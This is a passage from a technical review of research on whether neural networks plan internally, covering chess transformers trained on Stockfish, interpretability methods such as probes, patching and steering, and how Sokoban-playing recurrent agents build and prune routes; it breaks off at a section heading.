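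The engineers built that outer program, which searches one move deep. It is still unclear whether the transformer itself considers later moves when it evaluates each option. Ruoss and colleagues compared it with other players in a tournament, and the table gives the resulting Elo ratings, the standard measure of chess strength. When AlphaZero and Leela used search, they ran 400 simulations per move.

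| Player | Without tree search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 (policy), 1992 (value) | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2292 (policy), 2418 (value) | 2858 |
| Largest transformer of Ruoss and colleagues | 2299 | – |
| Stockfish 16, the transformer's teacher | – | 2711 |

The transformer is rated 412 points below its teacher, a gap at which the stronger player would be expected to score about 91%. Against humans in fast online games it reached a rating of 2895, which Ruoss and colleagues call grandmaster level. Miłosz and colleagues think "master" is safer, because online ratings run high and nobody has tested such networks in slow games. The transformer also had some help from Stockfish in finishing games. Its training data gave every forced checkmate the same value, 100%, so it often could not distinguish a quick win from a slow one and could switch between winning plans without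 finishing the game. When its top five moves all looked winning and Stockfish agreed, the program played Stockfish's choice.

### Why a good copy need not search

The results of Ruoss and colleagues support the claim that their transformer approximates the answers of Stockfish's search-based algorithm, which is narrower than their conclusion that it contains an approximation of the algorithm itself. Training compares the network's output with a number from Stockfish, and that number doesn't include the positions Stockfish examined to calculate it.

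*Learning through Internalization* (2026) describes an extreme case. A slow program runs a minimax search, which assumes that each side will make its best reply, and uses a linear model to evaluate the positions where the search stops. Training then adjusts the linear model to reproduce the search result directly. The linear model only computes a weighted sum of its inputs, so it cannot generate moves or compare replies, however closely its output matches the search result.

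A transformer can compute far more than a weighted sum, so it might search. Ruoss and colleagues rule out simple memorization because only 1.33% of their puzzle positions appeared in the training data, but the network could still be using heuristics, which can work on new positions too. They also tested depth, because a network could carry out successive steps of a search in successive layers. With the number of parameters held constant, puzzle accuracy was 54.7% with 2 layers, 40.5% with 4, 79.5% with 8, 81.3% with 16 and 79.5% with 32. Depth helped up to a point, but it would also help heuristics that build on one another.

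Another reason puzzle scores are weak evidence is that they can rise while playing strength falls. A network that Miłosz and colleagues trained only on puzzles made the largest gains in their study at puzzle solving but lost about 260 Elo points in playing strength.

Unfamiliar positions should be a better test. In *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) trained a transformer of the same size to predict Stockfish's best move directly, then entered it in tournaments against five weakened versions of Stockfish. It came third of six in standard chess and fifth in Chess960, which shuffles the starting pieces. In Horde, where White has 36 pawns and no king, it came last against versions of an engine adapted to the game. On artificial boards crowded with knights and rooks, 90% of its moves were legal but only 2% matched Stockfish's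 first choice.

The network's ability to follow the rules evidently carried over much better than its ability to choose good moves. We would expect this from heuristics fitted to ordinary chess, but a network that searched could fail in the same way if it evaluated positions poorly. Hamrick and colleagues' breadth-first search failed this way even with an exact simulator.

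## How researchers look for a plan inside a network

Researchers test whether a network plans in several ways. Observing its behaviour supports the weakest claims about what happens inside it, and analysing its weights supports the strongest, but every method has a typical way of failing.

### Behaviour

Researchers can run two tests without access to a network's activations. They can give the network more computation on an unchanged input, as Guez and colleagues did with their pause, or they can test it on unfamiliar cases. Taufeeque and colleagues, for example, extended their Sokoban network to much larger puzzles than those it was trained on. A network that passes both tests is probably not retrieving stored answers, but it may not be planning either, because a collection of heuristics can also pass both.

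The tests can also miss a plan. A player that completes its plan in the first round gains nothing from a pause, and researchers can't give a standard transformer extra rounds within a forward pass because it has a fixed number of layers.

### Linear probes

A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads a property off a network's activations. To build one, researchers run the network on many inputs, save the activations h at some layer, and label each case with the property y, such as the direction in which the agent later pushes a box. They then fit the probe

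ŷ = g(Wh + b),

where g turns scores into probabilities, and test it on cases they held back. Only W and b change, and the network itself stays as it was.

A probe's accuracy means little without baselines. Suppose a probe predicts the direction of a push ten moves ahead and is right 80% of the time. Boxes near the left wall mostly go right, so a probe given only the board might reach 65%. The same kind of probe might reach 70% on a network of the same design with random weights, because random weights also mix information from neighbouring squares. Training the network would then account for only 10 of the 80 percentage points.

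In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on networks' internal workings, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) also recommend training the probe on randomly labeled inputs and subtracting its accuracy on those labels from its accuracy on the real property. If the difference is small, the probe may be memorizing labels. For text, *Where's the Plan?* used a baseline based only on how common each token is. On ordinary prose, its probes did no better than this baseline at predicting the token eight places ahead.

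A more complex probe usually scores higher, but if it has several layers of its own, it could solve part of the puzzle from the board stored in the activations and output a plan that the network never made. Barez and colleagues therefore prefer the simplest probe that works. Low accuracy doesn't show that there is no plan, because the network may store one in a form that a weighted sum can't extract.

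### Information that a network holds but does not use

Even an accurate probe with good baselines does not establish that a model is planning. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, imagine a model that always outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. When it is about to output 2, its activations indicate its place in the sequence, which determines every later number. A probe could therefore predict the 6 perfectly, even though the model only has to produce the next number each time and does not output 2 in order to reach 6.

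A probe can recover information that the next layer doesn't use. Suppose a layer's activations are h = (3, 5) and the next layer computes 2h₁ + 0h₂. A probe can recover the 5 exactly by putting all its weight on h₂, but the next layer multiplies h₂ by zero, so changing the 5 to 50 would have no effect on the result.

Hanna and Ameisen tested for this gap by asking language models to continue a children's story with a sentence that introduced a new animal. They trained a probe on the activations at the last token of the request, before the model wrote anything, to predict which of four common animals would appear. For Llama-3 8B, the probe's F1 score, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1, was between 0.6 and 0.7 in nearly every layer. They then replaced all the activations at that token with those from a request that had led to a different animal. In every model they tested, the story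 switched to that animal less than 10% of the time.

What the probes found at the last token had little influence on the story, though the models may have kept relevant information at other tokens, which the replacement did not change. *Where's the Plan?* reports a similar gap between what probes find and what influences the output for rhymes in most of the models it examined.

### The logit lens

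A language model's last step multiplies its final activations by a matrix, W_U, to give every possible token a score, or logit. The logit lens applies that matrix early, at layer ℓ:

logits_ℓ = W_U h_ℓ.

The token with the highest score at a given layer is the model's provisional output, the one it would produce if the computation stopped there. Researchers can score tokens at intermediate layers because every layer of a transformer adds to the same residual stream. Given the sequence A B C A B, a 12-layer model might rank C among its top 20 candidates by layer 6 and first at the final layer. If a word that is not due until the end of a line scores highly at the start of that line, this is possible evidence of a plan.

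Unlike a probe, the logit lens isn't trained, so it can't learn to solve the task. Its typical error is a false negative, because it produces noise when an early layer stores information in a different format from the one the output step uses.

The tuned lens addresses this by training a translation for each layer to match the final output, but the translation can then skip the intermediate steps that would reveal a plan. According to Barez and colleagues, a newer method called the Jacobian lens is better suited to latent planning. It estimates how a layer's activations tend to affect outputs at the current position and later ones, averaged over many prompts. It still reads one token at a time, and its results are noisy in early layers. With any of these lenses, the later layers may also not use a word that the lens shows.

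### Decoding imagined boards

Wichers, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *Visualizing Neural Network Imagination*, applied the same idea to grids instead of words. They used Conway's Game of Life, in which the cells of a grid live or die at each step according to fixed rules, and trained recurrent networks to predict a later grid from the first one. An encoder turned the first grid into activations, a recurrent part updated them several times, and a decoder turned the result back into a grid. After training, they applied the decoder to the activations between updates, which had not been scored during training.

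In networks with three updates, the decoded grids scored 0.99 on average, where 1 means that every intermediate grid matched a true one in at least 95% of its cells. The networks also learned to produce the second and third grids thousands of training steps before the fourth, the one they had to predict. They had evidently learned to simulate the game step by step. A planner might predict the results of its moves in the same way, although this simulation is not planning, since the Game of Life involves no choices.

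Wichers, Tao and colleagues (2024) studied an AlphaZero chess model in *Visualizing neural network planning*, a post on the same project. They trained a decoder to recover the current board from the first layer and the board after the chosen move from the last layer shared by the policy and value. On the layers in between, the decoder often produced the current board with pieces added or missing, seemingly at random. For some layers it produced legal queen moves, but not consistently. They found no evidence of planning.

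This null result is weak evidence against planning for several reasons. Wichers and colleagues also trained the encoder and decoder of the Game of Life networks to reproduce the first grid, which encouraged a single format throughout. Without this extra training, the score fell to 0.56, and the chess model had been trained without it. The chess model might also plan without representing whole boards, using single moves or, as the post suggests, broad aims such as attacking on the kingside. Finally, there was no chess network known to contain imagined boards, so the decoder's ability to find them could not be checked. In the same year, Jenner and colleagues found look-ahead in a different chess network by changing its activations.

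### Activation patching and ablation

Activation patching tests whether a network uses a piece of information. Researchers run the network on two inputs, such as two chess boards that differ by one pawn, and save its activations on the second. They then rerun the first input, but replace one activation with its saved counterpart and let the rest of the computation continue. If the output changes, it depends on that activation.

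A common measure of the change uses log-odds. If a move has probability p, its log-odds are L(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)), and the effect of a patch is

L(p before) − L(p after).

Suppose the network gives a move a probability of 0.8, and patching the square where the player's next piece would land lowers this to 0.5. The odds fall from 4:1 to 1:1, so the log-odds fall from 1.39 to 0, an effect of 1.39. Log-odds are useful because they give more weight to changes near certainty. A fall in probability from 0.99 to 0.97 is an effect of 1.12, while a fall from 0.50 to 0.48 is an effect of only 0.08.

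Researchers can also measure how much of the difference between the network's outputs on two inputs a patch accounts for. If the move has log-odds of 1.39 on one board and −1.39 on the other, and a patch from the first board into the second raises the second board's log-odds to 0, the patch has recovered half the gap. Barez and colleagues warn that this measure becomes erratic when the two inputs give nearly the same output.

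Ablation removes an activation instead, by setting it to zero or to its average over many inputs. It can also turn a probe into a causal test. If w is the direction the probe reads, researchers replace h with

h − ((h·w)/(w·w)) w,

which removes everything along that direction. In the small example above, h = (3, 5) and w = (0, 1), so h becomes (3, 0). The next layer still computes 6, which confirms that it did not use the second number.

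Both methods can give false positives. Setting an activation to zero may give later layers a value they never receive in normal operation, and they may malfunction for that reason alone. Researchers check for this by also damaging random parts of the same size. *Where's the Plan?* also patched in zeros and activations from an unrelated sentence about the weather, and neither shifted the output towards the target rhyme as the real patch did.

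False negatives arise because networks have backups. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, note that later parts of a network can partly make up for the loss of ablated attention heads. Information may also travel by several routes at once. In one model, *Where's the Plan?* found that patching any single attention head had no measurable effect, but patching five together had a large effect.

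### Steering

Steering adds a chosen direction to the activations:

h′ = h + αv.

Here α sets the strength, and v is often the average activation in one situation minus the average in another. The advantage of this method is that researchers can predict the new behaviour. For example, if they add a direction for "this box goes left" in a Sokoban agent, the agent should first walk to the right-hand side of the box, where it has to stand to push it left. If it does, damage to the network is unlikely to explain the change in behaviour.

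False positives typically come from steering too strongly. Hanna and Ameisen found that strong steering could make a language model write the chosen word where it did not fit, or write only that word. Steering can also succeed on a network that responds to an inserted plan but would not have formed one itself. It can miss a real plan if the steering vector v averages over cases that the network handles differently.

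Even a causal effect may not be enough to show planning. Hanna and Ameisen give the example of a model completing "The capital of Texas" with "is Austin". The model may already represent "Austin" when it reads "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin". But it would probably have written "is" whatever the capital was. They count a representation of a future word as a plan only if it also influences the words leading up to that word.

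### Circuits of sparse features

Probes and steering directions test properties that researchers thought of beforehand. Transcoders can turn up others. A transcoder is a wider network that researchers train to imitate one of the blocks between a transformer's attention steps, which turns activations h into an output h′:

z = f(W_enc h + b_enc), h′ ≈ W_dec z + b_dec.

The entries of z are called features. Training pushes most of them to zero on any given input, which researchers hope will make each one respond to a single concept. The transcoders that Hanna and Ameisen used have 163,840 features per layer. To label a feature, researchers look at the texts that activate it most and the tokens whose scores it raises.

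To trace a circuit, researchers replace each block with its transcoder, add a correction for the transcoder's error on the input being studied, and hold the attention weights fixed. The input to each feature is then a sum of contributions from earlier features, so they can calculate exactly how much each earlier feature adds. The resulting diagram of influences can show, for example, a feature for "accountant" activating features that favour "an" over "a".

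Because the attention weights are held fixed, the diagram leaves out any influence a plan has through changing which tokens the network attends to. The transcoder may also lack a feature for something the network represents. Hanna and Ameisen found features for the number 1 more often than for larger numbers, and could not tell whether this was due to the models or the transcoders.

Feature labels are a common source of false positives. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes two features that were both active when a model answered a question about the colour of grass. Both appeared to stand for "green", but suppressing one changed the answer to "Red", while suppressing the other had no effect. The second feature was involved in numerical colour codes, and suppressing it when the question asked for the code for green changed the answer to the code for blue. A feature labelled as a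 future move could mislead researchers in the same way.

In a test on ten groups of similar features, a language model had to identify the feature that affected the output. On a scale where 0 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, it scored 0.446 with the usual descriptions and 0.355 when it was also told which later features each feature influenced.

Some researchers work with the network's own units, or neurons, instead. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons give as sparse a description as features from sparse autoencoders, which are close relatives of transcoders. They traced circuits directly on neurons, which avoids a transcoder's errors. Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases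 they sampled. But they usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, and a plan could be spread across just as many.

### Reading the algorithm from the weights

A circuit traced for one input may not describe what happens on another. But the weights are the same for every input, so an algorithm found in them should apply to untested boards. Suppose one number per square stands for "push right from here", and a large positive weight connects each square's number to the one on its right. Each round of computation would then extend a rightward path by one square. Researchers could predict how many rounds a path needs and what deleting the weight would do.

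In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) analysed a Sokoban network in this way and described the result as partial. A partial account may be coherent and still omit the parts that contribute most to the network's performance. To check for this, Barez and colleagues suggest running the network with only the parts in the account, and then with only the rest. If a network solves 90% of levels when intact, 72% with the described parts alone and 18% without them, those parts keep 80% of its performance and removing them reduces it by 80%.

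Failure to find an algorithm is weak evidence that none exists, especially in a model with billions of weights. In December 2026, Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from its long-standing focus on fully reverse-engineering models. It now puts more effort into work likely to help with safety soon, including monitoring activations. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning.

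### Rules for drawing conclusions

Hu and colleagues argue that researchers have become better at observing networks than at deciding what their observations prove. They propose rules of inference, drawing on similar difficulties in neuroscience. They start from the premise that every result depends on how researchers measured it. Patching, for example, can give different results if researchers change the replacement or the way they measure the output.

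They then ask researchers to treat the choice of neurons, features or circuits as a hypothesis, to show that the network uses the information it represents, and to separate whether a part matters from what it does. Zebra finches illustrate the last distinction. Briefly silencing one region of the bird's brain disrupts its singing at once, but after permanent damage to the same region the song recovers. The sudden silencing also disturbs other regions, so its effect is a poor guide to what the silenced region does.

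An experiment on planning in mice illustrates another rule, which concerns how parts work together. While a mouse waits to make a movement, activity on both sides of a motor area predicts what it will do. When researchers briefly silenced one side, its activity soon returned to the earlier pattern. When they silenced both, the activity had not recovered by the end of the wait. Evidently, either side could keep the plan and restore it to the other. A similar test on an artificial network would erase a plan in one place, check whether it returned, and then erase it in two places at once.

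Hu and colleagues also recommend repeating an analysis across networks trained from different random starts. If the same algorithm appears each time in different neurons, the algorithm is a better level of explanation than the neurons.

These rules don't specify how large an effect has to be, and Barez and colleagues concede that thresholds in their scheme may lack a theoretical basis. The rules are more useful for choosing the next experiment. Suppose patching a future move changes a network's current move. The future move might be part of a plan the network is evaluating, or the network might have recognised a familiar pattern that includes it. If the network is evaluating a plan, making the future move's outcome worse while leaving the pattern intact should lead it to choose a different move.

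## Plans inside agents trained on Sokoban

Sokoban is well suited to testing planning because a push that looks good can ruin the level many moves later. In this small level, # is a wall, P the player, B a box and T a target.

```
##########
#...######
#.PBT..BT#
#...######
#...######
##########
```

The player could immediately push the nearer box right onto a target and earn a point. But the box would then block the corridor, and because the player can't pull it out, the far box would never reach its target. To solve the level, the player has to walk around the nearer box, push it down, and go along the corridor to deal with the far box. Only then can it come back, push the nearer box up again and move it onto its target. The immediate push would be correct if the corridor were empty, so the player has to take account of a box several squares away to avoid the mistake.

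Sokoban is PSPACE-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem that a computer can solve with memory that grows polynomially with the size of the problem. Guez and colleagues sorted their levels into three grades of difficulty. They generated the standard levels at random. For the medium set, they kept only levels that a small trained network failed ten times in a row with its memory wiped at every step. The hard set contains levels that a stronger network failed ten times.

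### Behaviour that resembles planning

Each of the DRC's three layers updates a square's numbers using those of the neighbouring squares. The weights are the same everywhere, so a rule learned in one part of the board applies in the rest. The network runs three rounds per move, and after each round the top layer's output feeds back into the bottom layer. Guez and colleagues expected a planner to cope with new situations, learn from relatively few examples and make good use of extra time.

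After a billion steps of training, the DRC solved 99% of unseen standard levels. A large ResNet, a deep network with no memory between moves, solved 96%. Designs with more built-in planning machinery did worse. The imagination-augmented agent solved 84% and an adapted value iteration network solved 56%. When Guez and colleagues trained the DRC on only 10,000 levels, it did 6.5 percentage points worse on new levels than on its training levels. The gap was 33.5 points for a version with one layer and one round per move. The full DRC also lost only 3.5% of its performance on levels with seven boxes after training on levels with four.

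The best-known of these results is that extra time helps the agent. Taufeeque and colleagues trained their own DRC and measured this effect more exactly. Repeating the first observation six times raised the share of medium levels solved by 4.7 percentage points, and the gain shrank slightly beyond 16 repeats. With the pause, 6.9% of levels went from unsolved to solved and 2.2% from solved to unsolved. In the levels solved only with the pause, the agent without it had pushed its first box onto a target about four steps too early, a mistake that is easy to make in the small level above.

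### A map of future moves

Bush and colleagues looked for a plan in the activations of a DRC that solves 97.3% of unseen levels. They guessed that it would store its plan square by square, because what happens on a Sokoban square depends mostly on its neighbours. They therefore probed each square for two concepts:

- *Agent approach direction*: whether the agent will step onto this square again and, if so, in which direction it will be moving the next time.
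- *Box push direction*: whether the agent will push a box off this square again and, if so, in which direction the next such push will go.

Each concept has five possible labels: up, down, left, right and never. If the player solves the small level as described, the nearer box's square starts with the push label "down". After that push, the label becomes "right", because the next box to leave the square will go right. The labels depend on later behaviour, so the researchers had to let the agent finish a level before labelling its first board.

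Each layer of the network stores 32 numbers per square in its long-term memory. The smallest probe used only the 32 numbers for one square and had 160 parameters, too few to compute much itself. A larger probe used the numbers for a three-by-three block of squares. As a baseline, Bush and colleagues trained the same kinds of probe on the raw board. They scored each probe by the unweighted average of its F1 scores for the five labels, because most squares are labelled "never" and a probe could be right most of the time by always predicting that label. The table gives the results for the network's best layer.

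| What the probe reads | Agent approach direction | Box push direction |
|---|---|---|
| Activations at one square | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Board contents at one square | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| Activations at nine squares | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Board contents at nine squares | 0.46 | 0.52 |

Reading more squares helped the baseline probe on the raw board much more than it helped the probe on the network's activations. This suggests that the network stores each prediction at the square it concerns. The baseline is weak, though, because a weighted sum of nine squares' contents can't trace a route around walls. An untrained network of the same design would have been a stronger baseline.

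Bush and colleagues also tested whether the agent stores a list of moves. They trained probes on a whole layer to predict the agent's action at each point from one to ten steps ahead. These did only a little better than probes trained on the board. The plan therefore looks like an incomplete map with arrows on it. As Taufeeque and colleagues point out, arrows for the boxes don't show which box to move first or how the player gets from one box to the next.

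On hard levels, Taufeeque and colleagues' probe correctly predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps before they happened. This figure excludes the first five steps of each level, when the plan was still forming.

### Plans that improve with time

Those early steps are the most informative for the dispute about the pause. Bush and colleagues held their agent still for five steps, which gave it 15 extra rounds of computation, and applied their probes after every round. Averaged over 1,000 levels, the decoded arrows matched the agent's later behaviour better as the rounds went on, so the extra time was improving the plan itself.

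They also built levels like the one above with corridors of 2, 6, 10 and 14 squares. If information about the far box has to travel back to the entrance, longer corridors should need longer pauses. The agent needed no pause to solve at least half of the levels with 2-square corridors, a two-step pause with 10-square corridors and a three-step pause with 14-square corridors. In the longest corridors, the decoded plan at first had the player push the nearer box onto the target. During the pause, a path in the plan grew backwards from the far end, and when it reached the entrance, the plan for the nearer box changed. Heuristics could produce this pattern only if they passed information along the corridor, much as numbers spread through the maze in the maze example.

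An agent playing normally does not get a free pause, but Taufeeque and colleagues found that it often makes one for itself. It sometimes walks in a circle and returns to where it started without touching a box, even though every step costs a small penalty. They call this pacing, and recorded 13,702 such cycles on medium levels, mostly starting within the first five steps. Four results suggest that the agent paces to gain computing time:

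- On hard levels, the plan was worse than usual when a cycle began. Its F1 score was 51%, against 68% at matching times in other levels. It then improved by 0.96 points per step, compared with 0.60 outside cycles.
- Forcing the agent to wait for six steps at the start removed about 75% of the early cycles.
- When the researchers replaced a cycle with a forced wait of the same length, the agent then followed its original route for at least 30 steps in at least 60% of levels.
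- They trained new agents that could choose to stand still at a lower cost than moving. As standing still became cheaper, these agents did more of it and less walking in circles, while the total time spent on the two stayed about the same.

Some cycles are probably accidents, since plan improvement during cycles overlapped with improvement outside them. There is also little sign that the network represents its own pacing, as a probe for this reached an F1 score of only 31%, compared with 13% for always answering "yes". Training could still have favoured pacing, because wasting a few steps reduces reward less than ruining a level.

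Bush and colleagues looked for a similar connection during training. They saved a copy of the agent every million steps for the first 50 million steps and measured how well they could decode the two concepts from each copy. They also counted how many more of 1,000 medium levels each copy solved after a five-step pause. The two measures rose together, and the copies whose plans improved most during the pause also tended to gain the most levels. We would expect this if the agent uses the decoded plan, but many abilities improve at once early in training, so the correlation can't establish that the plan caused the gain.

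### Rewriting the plan

To test whether the arrows affect what the agent does, Bush and colleagues changed them by adding the probe's weights for a label to the 32 numbers at a chosen square. They did this in 200 levels where the player could take a short or a long route to the boxes, and in 200 where the agent could push a box along a short or a long route to a target. Without intervention, the agent chose the short route. At every step, the researchers added "never" to the squares along the short route. They also added an arrow at the start of the long route until the agent followed it. They counted a success only if the agent used the long route and still solved the level. For comparison, they repeated the procedure with random vectors of similar size.

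| Layer changed | Agent routes: probe | Agent routes: random | Box routes: probe | Box routes: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random directions succeeded surprisingly often, perhaps because almost any disturbance on the short route can steer the agent away from it. Their results also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 38 percentage points across five random probes for agent routes at layer 3. The box result at the same layer is more convincing, because random directions almost never produced it. Part of the effect came from closing the short route, since success fell when the researchers added only the arrow for the long one, and it fell much more for agent routes than for box routes.

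Another of their experiments is better evidence of look-ahead. They built 200 more levels with the corridor trap, none of which the agent could solve without a pause. In one version of the test, they added a single arrow at the corridor entrance, representing the player's step into the corridor and containing no instruction about the box. When they added it at layer 2, the agent often pushed the box out of the way and solved the level, as it would have done after a pause. Changing a later move had changed the present one in the way the puzzle requires.

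Directly changing the box's arrow at layer 2 worked no better than using a random direction, but at layer 3 it worked much better than changing the player's arrow. Bush and colleagues suggest that the network detects conflicts between parts of its plan at layer 2 or just after it, and is still updating the box routes at layer 3.

Purpose-built levels make such effects easy to see but may not be typical. Taufeeque and colleagues tried to redirect boxes in 24,000 cases taken from standard hard levels. Their method was more precise, raising the score of the chosen direction only as far as necessary and setting the others to zero. The box moved as intended in 49% of cases. Because the agent seemed to resist changes that would have trapped a box, they also measured how often at least one of the three alternative directions worked. That figure was 83%.

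Changing the player's arrows had the intended effect in only 7% of cases, or 21% by the more generous count. The 98.8% in Bush and colleagues' levels is compatible with this result because the player there had two routes to the same boxes, so the box plan left the choice of route open. Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the agent follows its box plan where it can and uses the player's arrows as secondary guidance.

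Once the researchers stopped imposing a poor plan, the agent usually switched to a better one. This may mean that it corrects its plans. But the researchers had changed only one square at a time, so the agent's original plan may have remained intact for the rest of the board.

### How far the agent evaluates its plans

These experiments show that the agent forms a plan and acts on it. Bush and colleagues' definition of planning also requires the agent to evaluate its plans, and their evidence for this is mostly illustrated examples. In one, the decoded plan first sends a box down a corridor along the shortest route to a target. The box would cut the player off from another box there, and within a few rounds the plan switches to a longer route. In other examples, the plan assigns two boxes to the same target and then moves one of them to a different target.

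Bush and colleagues also changed the walls during play. When a new wall blocked the planned route, the agent found another in all five examples. When they removed a wall to open a shorter route, the agent switched to it in three examples and kept to the longer route in two. The researchers suggest the network may treat some routes as finished and stop working on them. Ten selected examples can't show how often the agent adapts to either kind of change, but the two failures are more consistent with an agent that repairs broken plans than with one that keeps comparing its plan with alternatives.

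The agent even produced routes from boxes to targets on boards with no player, where its actions could have no effect. It evidently doesn't need to simulate the player's moves from a starting square to produce a route for a box.

Taufeeque and colleagues found no sign of a more explicit kind of evaluation, in which the network holds several plans at once, gives each a value and picks the best. By probing a whole layer, they could recover the network's estimate of its total future reward almost perfectly, but they found no separate values for different plans. The number of pauses a level required also had little relation to the number of positions the search algorithm A* had to examine. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not search in this sense, though it might search by some other criterion.

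The agent can also get stuck in ways that a good evaluation of whole plans should prevent. In one level, it put a box on a target, removed it, put a second box there, and repeated this indefinitely. Such failures are rare. The corridor experiments provide quantitative evidence that the agent can detect when one part of its plan makes another impossible, but the evidence that it scores and compares complete plans is much weaker. Taufeeque and colleagues later studied the network's weights to find out how it computes the plan.

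### Other agents and other games

The DRC is well suited to planning in Sokoban because its memory is laid out like the board and it repeats its computation, so the result might not carry over to other designs. Bush and colleagues also tested a more ordinary recurrent network, a nine-layer version that runs only once per move. It solved 94.2% of unseen levels and gained 5.3% on medium levels when given a five-step pause. They decoded both concepts from some of its later layers and used them to steer it, but had to make the added directions four times as strong.

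Memory is not essential either. A ResNet has to compute its plan from scratch at every move, but Taufeeque and colleagues could predict about 80% of box moves 50 steps ahead from a ResNet with nine blocks of layers. The plan improved through the early and middle layers, rather than from one move to the next as in the DRC. In Bush and colleagues' 24-block ResNet, predictions of box moves improved until about the tenth block and predictions of the player's moves until about the sixteenth. They infer that this network computes the box routes first and then the player's moves. Steering it worked very well at the first block, even though the probes were more accurate at later blocks.

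The results are much less complete for Mini PacMan, a game in which the player eats food in a maze while ghosts chase it. Bush and colleagues trained a DRC on the game and probed for the player's future path to the end of the level, but found little. Probes limited to the next 16 steps did better, and the decoded paths often led to a nearby target, such as a pill that makes the ghosts edible. The agent also revised large parts of these paths more often than in Sokoban. Bush and colleagues call the results very preliminary and think that the concepts they probed for only roughly match whatever the network uses. They report no steering experiments in Mini PacMan.

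In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan (2026) trained a standard recurrent network on a task less like a puzzle. In ForageWorld, a 96-by-96 grid, an agent sees only its surroundings and has to find food and water, sleep and avoid predators. Patches of food run out and slowly refill, and the agent starts in a new world each time it dies. The agent learned to explore in loops around its starting point, then to travel more directly between patches it had found. It preferred patches that it had visited recently and that had supplied more food. A decoder could use the network's hidden state to predict the agent's position accurately at least 50 to 100 steps ahead, which the researchers consider a strong sign of planning.

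This evidence is weaker than the evidence from Sokoban. The decoder was a recurrent network, so it may have worked out some of the future path from the agent's current position and habits. The researchers had also trained the agent to keep track of its position, which would have made its position easier to decode. Most importantly, the evidence comes only from decoding and behaviour. To find out whether the predicted positions are part of a plan, researchers would have to change the destination in the hidden state and see whether the agent sets off in a different direction.

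## How the Sokoban network builds and revises a plan

Probes can show that the Sokoban network holds a plan and acts on it, but not how it works the plan out. To find out, Taufeeque and colleagues examined the weights of a DRC with three layers and three rounds per move. The network has only 1.28 million parameters. *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans* compares this with 124 million for GPT-2 small, an early language model.

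### Path channels

Each layer stores 32 numbers for every square. Taking the same number from every square gives a map of the board, called a channel, and the three layers have 96 channels in total. Many are path channels, each of which represents future moves of either the boxes or the player in one direction. If a "box right" channel is strongly active at a square, the player will push a box on that square to the right. A plan to push a box down twice and then right twice appears as two active squares in a "down" channel and two in a "right" channel.

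To label the channels, the researchers predicted each one's activity from five features of the current board, such as empty targets, and twelve features of future moves. Some channels store a move a square or two away from where it will happen, so the researchers also tried shifted versions of the features. For the box channels, the predictions had an average correlation of 0.66 with the real activity, but only 0.21 when based on the current board alone.

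Two boxes may leave the same square in different directions, or one box may leave it twice, as the nearer box does in the corridor level shown earlier. The network handles such cases with two kinds of path channel. Short-term channels mostly represent moves in the next ten steps, while long-term channels represent later ones. While a short-term channel for the first push is active, it keeps the second push out of the short-term channels. Once the player has made the first push, the second is no longer kept out and moves from the long-term channels to the short-term ones.

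### Starting and extending a route

The network updates its channels with kernels, which are small grids of weights that it applies in the same way at every square. The real updates pass through several gates and layers. In simplified form, the new value of a "right" channel R at row r and column c, with a "down" channel D beside it, is

R′(r, c) = e(r, c) + a·R(r, c−1) + b·R(r, c+1) + t·D(r−1, c) + s·R(r, c) − w·D(r, c).

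Row numbers increase downwards and column numbers increase to the right. The first term, e, comes from the encoder, the part of the network that processes the board. Its kernels respond to boxes, targets and the player a few squares away. They start one "right" fragment at a box, which extends to the right, and another at a target, which extends back to the left. They start fragments for the other directions in the same way.

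The next two terms lengthen the fragments. If a push moves a box from column c−1 to column c, the following push may start at c, so the weight a extends the route forwards. If the plan needs a push at c+1, a box has to get there first, perhaps from c, so the weight b extends the route backwards. Taufeeque and colleagues call such weights "plan extension kernels".

The weight t handles turns. A box that arrives from above can continue to the right, so activity in "down" can start activity in "right". The turning weights are smaller than the straight ones, so the network tends to extend a route in a straight line until something stops it.

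These weights reflect the rules of Sokoban because they connect each push to the square where the box ends up. A planning program would keep this information in its model of the environment, or transition model, and the researchers describe the kernels as part of such a model. Other weights stop a route from extending past the target or into a wall by adding negative values at walls, targets and squares next to boxes.

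### Pruning a route that fails

The same kernels also spread negative values. If a route runs into a wall at column c+1, R becomes negative there, and the term b·R(r, c+1) lowers the value at column c. In the next round, column c lowers the value at c−1, and so on, until the network has erased the last part of the route. If the network is building a route backwards from a target and the obstacle is at the beginning of the route, the forward kernels spread the negative value in the other direction.

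Taufeeque and colleagues traced how the network revised a plan in a 20-by-20 level. The network extended a route backwards from the target to a junction, where the route could continue straight in a "down" channel or turn in a "right" channel. The straight branch became stronger, reached a wall, turned, and hit a second wall by the fifth step. A negative value then spread from that wall back along the branch and weakened the "down" activity at the junction. By the ninth step, the network had found a route that worked.

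To check that the negative value was responsible, the researchers forced the activation at the second wall to be positive. The network then kept a plan that ran through the wall.

This line of research began with a simpler network, described in the post *A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends*. The network spread positive values from the two ends of a path and negative values from dead ends. At a junction, the negative value continued only if all the arriving values were negative. The mazes had no loops, so removing the dead ends left a single path. But a Sokoban box may have several workable routes, so removing dead ends isn't enough to select one.

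### Choosing between two good routes

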